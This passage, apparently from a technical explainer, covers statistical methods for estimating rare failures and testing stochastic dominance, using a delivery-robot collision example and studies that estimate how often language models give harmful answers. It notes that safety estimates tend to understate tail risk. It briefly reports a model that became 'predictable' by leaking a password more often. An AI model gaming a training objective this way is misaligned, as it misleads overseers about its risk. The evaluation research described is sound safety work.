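Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.043 for 1,000 episodes and 0.014 for 10,000. The band covers all returns at once, but it is equally wide everywhere, so a collision rate of 0.001 is smaller than the margin at either sample size. Narrowing the margin to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million episodes.

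A tester who counts only one kind of event gets a much tighter limit. If the event has probability p per episode, the chance that n episodes pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n episodes without the event, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 10,000 such episodes, the limit is 0.03%, about 1/45 of the band's margin.

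Either limit gives a lower bound on CVaR if the tester knows the worst possible return. Suppose that return is −200, and every test episode returned 10. In the worst case the limit allows, the policy returns −200 instead of 10, a drop of 210 points, with probability equal to the limit. CVaR at level α is then at least 10 − 210 × limit/α, or −200 if the limit exceeds α.

| Clean episodes | α = 5%, using the band | α = 5%, using 3/n | α = 1%, using 3/n | α = 0.1%, using 3/n |
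|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −170 | −2.6 | −53 | −200 |
| 10,000 | −47 | 8.7 | 3.7 | −53 |
| 100,000 | −8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 3.7 |

Reducing α tenfold requires ten times as many accident-free episodes for the same guarantee. If the worst possible return is unknown, there is no guarantee, because an unseen kind of accident could be arbitrarily bad.

Samples that do contain collisions have a similar problem. CVaR divides an average shortfall by α, which also divides the error in that average by α. With 10,000 episodes, D's estimated CVaR has a standard error of about 1.3 at the 5% level, where the true value is 5.8, and about 6.6 at the 1% level, where the true value is −11.

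### Why estimates look too safe

Estimates of CVaR from a sample also tend to be too high, so they understate tail risk. CVaR can be written as the maximum, over all t, of an expression that contains an average. The estimate uses the t that maximizes this expression on the sample, so it is on average at least as high as the true CVaR. For example, D's CVaR at 0.1% is −200. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate is the single worst return, which is 10 in 37% of samples and −200 in the rest, for an average of −123.

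Sadana and colleagues show that the entropic measure has the same bias, because it takes the logarithm of an average and the logarithm is concave. At β = 0.05, D's true score is −62, but a sample without collisions gives an estimate of 10. In their insurance example, losses follow a standard skewed distribution with a mean of 2.4, and each insurer needs to charge a premium equal to its entropic risk. The more risk-averse insurers set their premiums well below that level, even with data on 500 past losses.

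A common correction is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the original one to see how the estimate behaves. The corrected estimate of risk is still too low, because the new samples cannot include a disaster that is missing from the original. Sadana and colleagues instead draw samples from a fitted mixture of normal distributions, one of which describes the tail. How well this works depends on how closely the fitted tail resembles the real one.

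Choosing among policies adds a second bias, the *optimizer's curse*, because the policy with the best estimate is often one with a lucky sample. If a training run produces ten policies that each collide as often as D, and the tester runs each for 1,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that at least one will have no collisions.

### What a dominance test can establish

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis* and rejects it if the data would be improbable under it. In many dominance tests, the null hypothesis is that X dominates Y, and it is rejected if X does clearly worse somewhere. A sample from D with no collisions gives no reason to reject the hypothesis that D dominates A, and even a few collisions are not enough. If D has k collisions and A has none in equally many episodes, the probability of that split under equal collision rates is about 1/2^k. This drops below 5% only at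 five collisions, and D takes about 5,000 episodes on average to have that many.

Failing to reject the null of dominance is therefore no evidence of dominance. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* makes an exception for tests that would very probably have detected a violation, and *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls it "simply wrong" to treat non-rejection as a guarantee. If it were one, a tester could establish almost any dominance claim by running very few episodes. The null of dominance is still useful when someone has built X to dominate Y. Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026) give the example of an investment portfolio constructed under dominance constraints, whose owner expects it to dominate the benchmark on new data too. A rejection would then show that the construction had failed.

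Davidson and Duclos (2013), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, start from the opposite hypothesis, that X does *not* dominate Y, so rejecting it leaves only dominance. But a test on whole distributions can rarely reject it. For any policy X, let X′ be the same policy except that, once in a billion episodes, it returns something worse than Y ever does. X′ does not dominate Y, yet over 10,000 episodes it produces the same data as X with probability 99.999%. A test that wrongly reports dominance for X′ at most 5% of the time can therefore report it for X at most 5.001% of the time, even if X does dominate Y.

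Davidson and Duclos's solution is *restricted dominance*, which compares the distribution functions only over a chosen range of returns. They say that in many settings it is the only form of dominance that data can usefully support. One version of the test divides the gap F_Y(z) − F_X(z) by its standard error at each z in the range, and X is judged to dominate Y only if the smallest ratio exceeds 1.645. The test needs no correction for checking many values of z, because X must pass at every one. Davidson's *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* extends the approach to second and higher orders.

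Between returns of 0 and 10, this test can confirm that B dominates A, and with 1,000 episodes for each robot it does so in about three experiments out of four. It can also confirm that D dominates A over the same range, usually with a couple of hundred episodes each. Both results are correct, but the second doesn't account for safety, because the range starts at 0 and the collisions are at −200. Extending the range to −200 would correctly make D fail, but B could no longer pass against A either, because neither ever returns less than 0 and the gap between them there is zero.

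Second-order tests can be unreliable when collisions are rare, although they seem more promising because the average shortfall below a target of 10 includes every collision, however low its score. These tests usually assume that averages are roughly normal, and an average that depends on one rare event is not. If a collision scored −1,000, D's average shortfall would be 1.01, about twice A's 0.5. In a sample of 1,000 episodes without a collision, however, D's shortfall is zero and the gap between the two policies is about 7 times its standard error. A test with a stated error rate of 5% would therefore wrongly report that D has the smaller shortfall in at least 37% of experiments.

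Testers often check results as they arrive and stop once the results look convincing, which raises the error rate of ordinary tests. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes tests that stay valid no matter how often testers check. They track the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The odds offer no expected gain if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. An operator could use such a test to watch for signs that a new robot does not dominate the old one.

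The paper shows, though, that one cannot expect to find a useful bet for confirming dominance, because two policies can each fail to dominate a reference while a mixture of them dominates it. Suppose the reference returns 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability. One policy returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another returns 5 with probability 3/4 and 10 otherwise. Neither dominates the reference, but an equal mixture of the two does. A bet with no expected gain under either policy has none under the mixture, so it cannot provide evidence that the mixture dominates.

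### Using another policy's data

Testing a dangerous policy in the real world may injure people, so operators would like to evaluate it from the records of an older policy. *Off-policy evaluation* does this by reweighting the recorded episodes. Each step of an episode has a ratio, which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The episode's weight is the product of these ratios. The new policy's distribution function at z is the probability that its return is z or less. The estimate of it is the total weight of the episodes that returned z or less, divided by the number of all recorded episodes. This estimate is correct on average if the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might.

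Yash Chandak and co-authors (2021) put confidence bands around this estimate, which bound the mean, the quantiles and CVaR all at once. Bands for two policies would also allow a dominance comparison before either is deployed. Audrey Huang and co-authors (2021) obtained error bounds for a class of risk measures in problems with a single decision.

The weights can become very large when the policies differ a lot. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, that episode gets a weight of about a million. Rare dangers make this problem worse. Suppose an operator has 100,000 episodes from an old policy. The new policy takes a shortcut over a busy crossing in half of its episodes, and one crossing in 1,000 ends in a collision, so its true collision rate is 0.05%.

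| How often the old policy used the crossing | Crossings in the data | Weight of each | Expected collisions in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 0.1 |
| Never | 0 | – | 0 |

In the first case the estimate is reasonable, since ten collisions with a weight of 5 give 50/100,000, or 0.05%. In the second, 90% of data sets contain no collision and give an estimate of zero, while one collision gives 0.5%, ten times the true rate. In the third, every recorded episode has a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to half the number of episodes. This shortfall is a sign that half of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the data. Many practitioners divide by the total weight to make estimates less noisy, but this hides the shortfall, and the new policy then appears perfectly safe.

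Another way to deal with missing data is to model uncertainty about the environment. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, start from a belief about the unknown transition probabilities, update it on a fixed batch of data, and apply a coherent risk measure to the loss across the environments that remain plausible. If a tester starts with all collision rates equally likely and then sees 1,000 episodes without a collision, the average rate under the updated belief is about 0.1%, and the average over the worst 5% of the belief is about 0.4%. If no recorded episode used a particular crossing, the estimate for that crossing depends entirely on the tester's initial belief.

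### Extrapolating from near misses

*Extreme-value theory* estimates events that are rarer than anything in the data. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*,

P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how thick the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, this becomes an exponential tail. An analyst fits σ and ξ to the worst outcomes seen so far and reads off the probability of worse ones, or the CVaR.

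The method needs outcomes that get worse by degrees. It doesn't work on D's returns, because none lie between 10 and −200. The distance by which the robot misses pedestrians would work better. If it passes within 50 cm of someone in one episode out of 100, and within 30 cm in one out of 1,000, an exponential tail implies 10 cm in one out of 10,000 and a collision in about one out of 32,000. This estimate assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, but a camera that fails to detect wheelchairs would cause collisions with no pattern of near misses beforehand.

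Near misses are natural to measure in language models, because the same prompt can produce many different responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* p as the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The paper converts p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls linearly with that value. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to higher scores.

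Suppose one prompt in 100 has p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has p of at least 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, 0.75. The forecast p for the worst prompt is therefore about 0.6% among 10,000 prompts, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the data. Their forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the baseline's was too low 72% of the time. In most tests, they measured the probability of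 one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt.

Even with a single source, a test set can lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that this lowers the forecast. They applied the forecast to real user prompts flagged as toxic, scored by the chance that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they tried, in one example by a factor of about 60.

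They argue that no forecaster can fix this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, and they propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. One test used a grid where 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has none of these 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. Their training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the agent's worst loss of return, compared with the best possible route, by a factor of 3.5. Training only for higher return improved the forecast about as much.

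A model trained only to be predictable can become so by failing more often. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, an early version of the method reduced the forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest leak probability from 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block a score's contribution to the training update when that contribution would raise the score.

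### Searching for failures and keeping track of their probability

Testers can also find failures faster by looking for them deliberately, but a list of failures does not show how often they would happen in normal use. Jones and colleagues note that testers can turn up failures too rare to matter this way, and can miss others by searching the wrong place.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability by reweighting episodes, as off-policy evaluation does, but the tester chooses the data source. Suppose a simulator makes pedestrians step into the road more often, which raises D's collision rate from 0.1% of episodes to 10%. Each collision then gets a weight of 1/100. A thousand episodes contain about 100 collisions, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.01/1,000, or 0.1%, with a typical error of a tenth of that. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the typical error would be as large as the rate itself.

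Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, then sample responses from it. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

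Rare harmful answers matter because models answer the same kinds of request many times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each, 74% got at least one. Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, rephrasing a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting the risk for another.

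The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also has the weakness shown in the crossing example. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, most samples will miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one episode in ten brings the robot within a metre of someone, one in ten of those brings it within 50 cm, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The tester estimates the probability of each stage separately, starting new runs from the episodes that passed the previous one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They need only the responses,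 so the method works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measure frequency over prompts generated by a fixed random procedure, which selects tokens with the help of another model. The resulting probabilities can be compared fairly between models, but Eshra and colleagues say they don't estimate how often such responses occur in real use.

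For still rarer events, a search may find nothing and return an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in transformers of one to four layers. Its splitting method works on the model's internal activations instead of its text inputs, which makes estimates of zero less common. The method often beat the strongest competing method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the competing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Under one common score of this kind, a tenfold underestimate is penalized nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. A method that tends to overestimate may well be the better choice for a safety audit.

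Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even during a test.

### Comparing language models by dominance

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, rank models by how close each comes to dominating the others. At first order, their *violation ratio* for X over Y is

∫_0^1 max(q_Y(p) − q_X(p), 0)² dp / ∫_0^1 (q_Y(p) − q_X(p))² dp.

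The second-order version replaces the quantiles q(p) with the running totals L(p). A ratio of 0 means X dominates, and a ratio of 1 means Y does.

This ratio squares the gaps, unlike the violation share in almost dominance, which compares plain areas and came to 29% for D over A. In the worst 0.1% of outcomes, D is 200 points below A, which contributes 0.001 × 200² = 40. From there to 5%, D is 10 points above A, which contributes 0.049 × 10² = 4.9. The first-order ratio for D over A is therefore 40/44.9, or 89%, and A ranks higher. The second-order ratio is only about 0.35%, so D ranks higher, because the collisions never put D's running total more than 0.2 behind, while its later lead of 0.29 lasts through the best 95% of outcomes. Second order is usually the more cautious comparison, but here the first-order ratio penalizes collisions and the second-order ratio barely does. Both ratios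 are zero in a sample without collisions.

Nitsure and colleagues rank many models by averaging each model's violation ratios against all the others. This always gives a ranking and needs no threshold, but adding or removing one model can change the order of the rest. They estimate the sampling error with a bootstrap and divide the permitted error rate by the number of pairs, which is 66 for twelve models. Their theory assumes that scores stay within fixed limits and have a smooth density, which excludes distributions like D's.

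One study compared twelve language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by the usual *mean win rate*, which counts how often a model beats the others, but close to last in the dominance rankings, because it did very badly when it lost. The study also compared the toxicity of five models, using about 200,000 completions from each, and found that the larger Llama 2 models were more toxic than the smaller ones. These samples are large enough to compare ordinary toxicity. But if a rare harm never appeared in 200,000 independent completions, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below about one in 67,000.

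Nitsure and colleagues mostly combine the measures into one score before comparing models, which can hide how the measures vary together. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares all the measures jointly. One model dominates another if there is a way to pair their outputs, preserving each model's output probabilities, so that the first is at least as good on every measure in every pair. With eight measures, halving the error of a direct estimate can take 256 times as many samples. Adding a fixed amount of smoothing, as RAD does, reduces this to about four times as many, but tests a slightly different relation.

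Some measures, such as human ratings, provide only a ranking. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) uses a generalized form of dominance that combines rankings with numerical scores without choosing weights for them. It also calculates how robust a verdict is if the data are not fully independent. This matters for safety tests because a set of 5,000 prompts may consist of a few hundred ideas, each reworded slightly many times.
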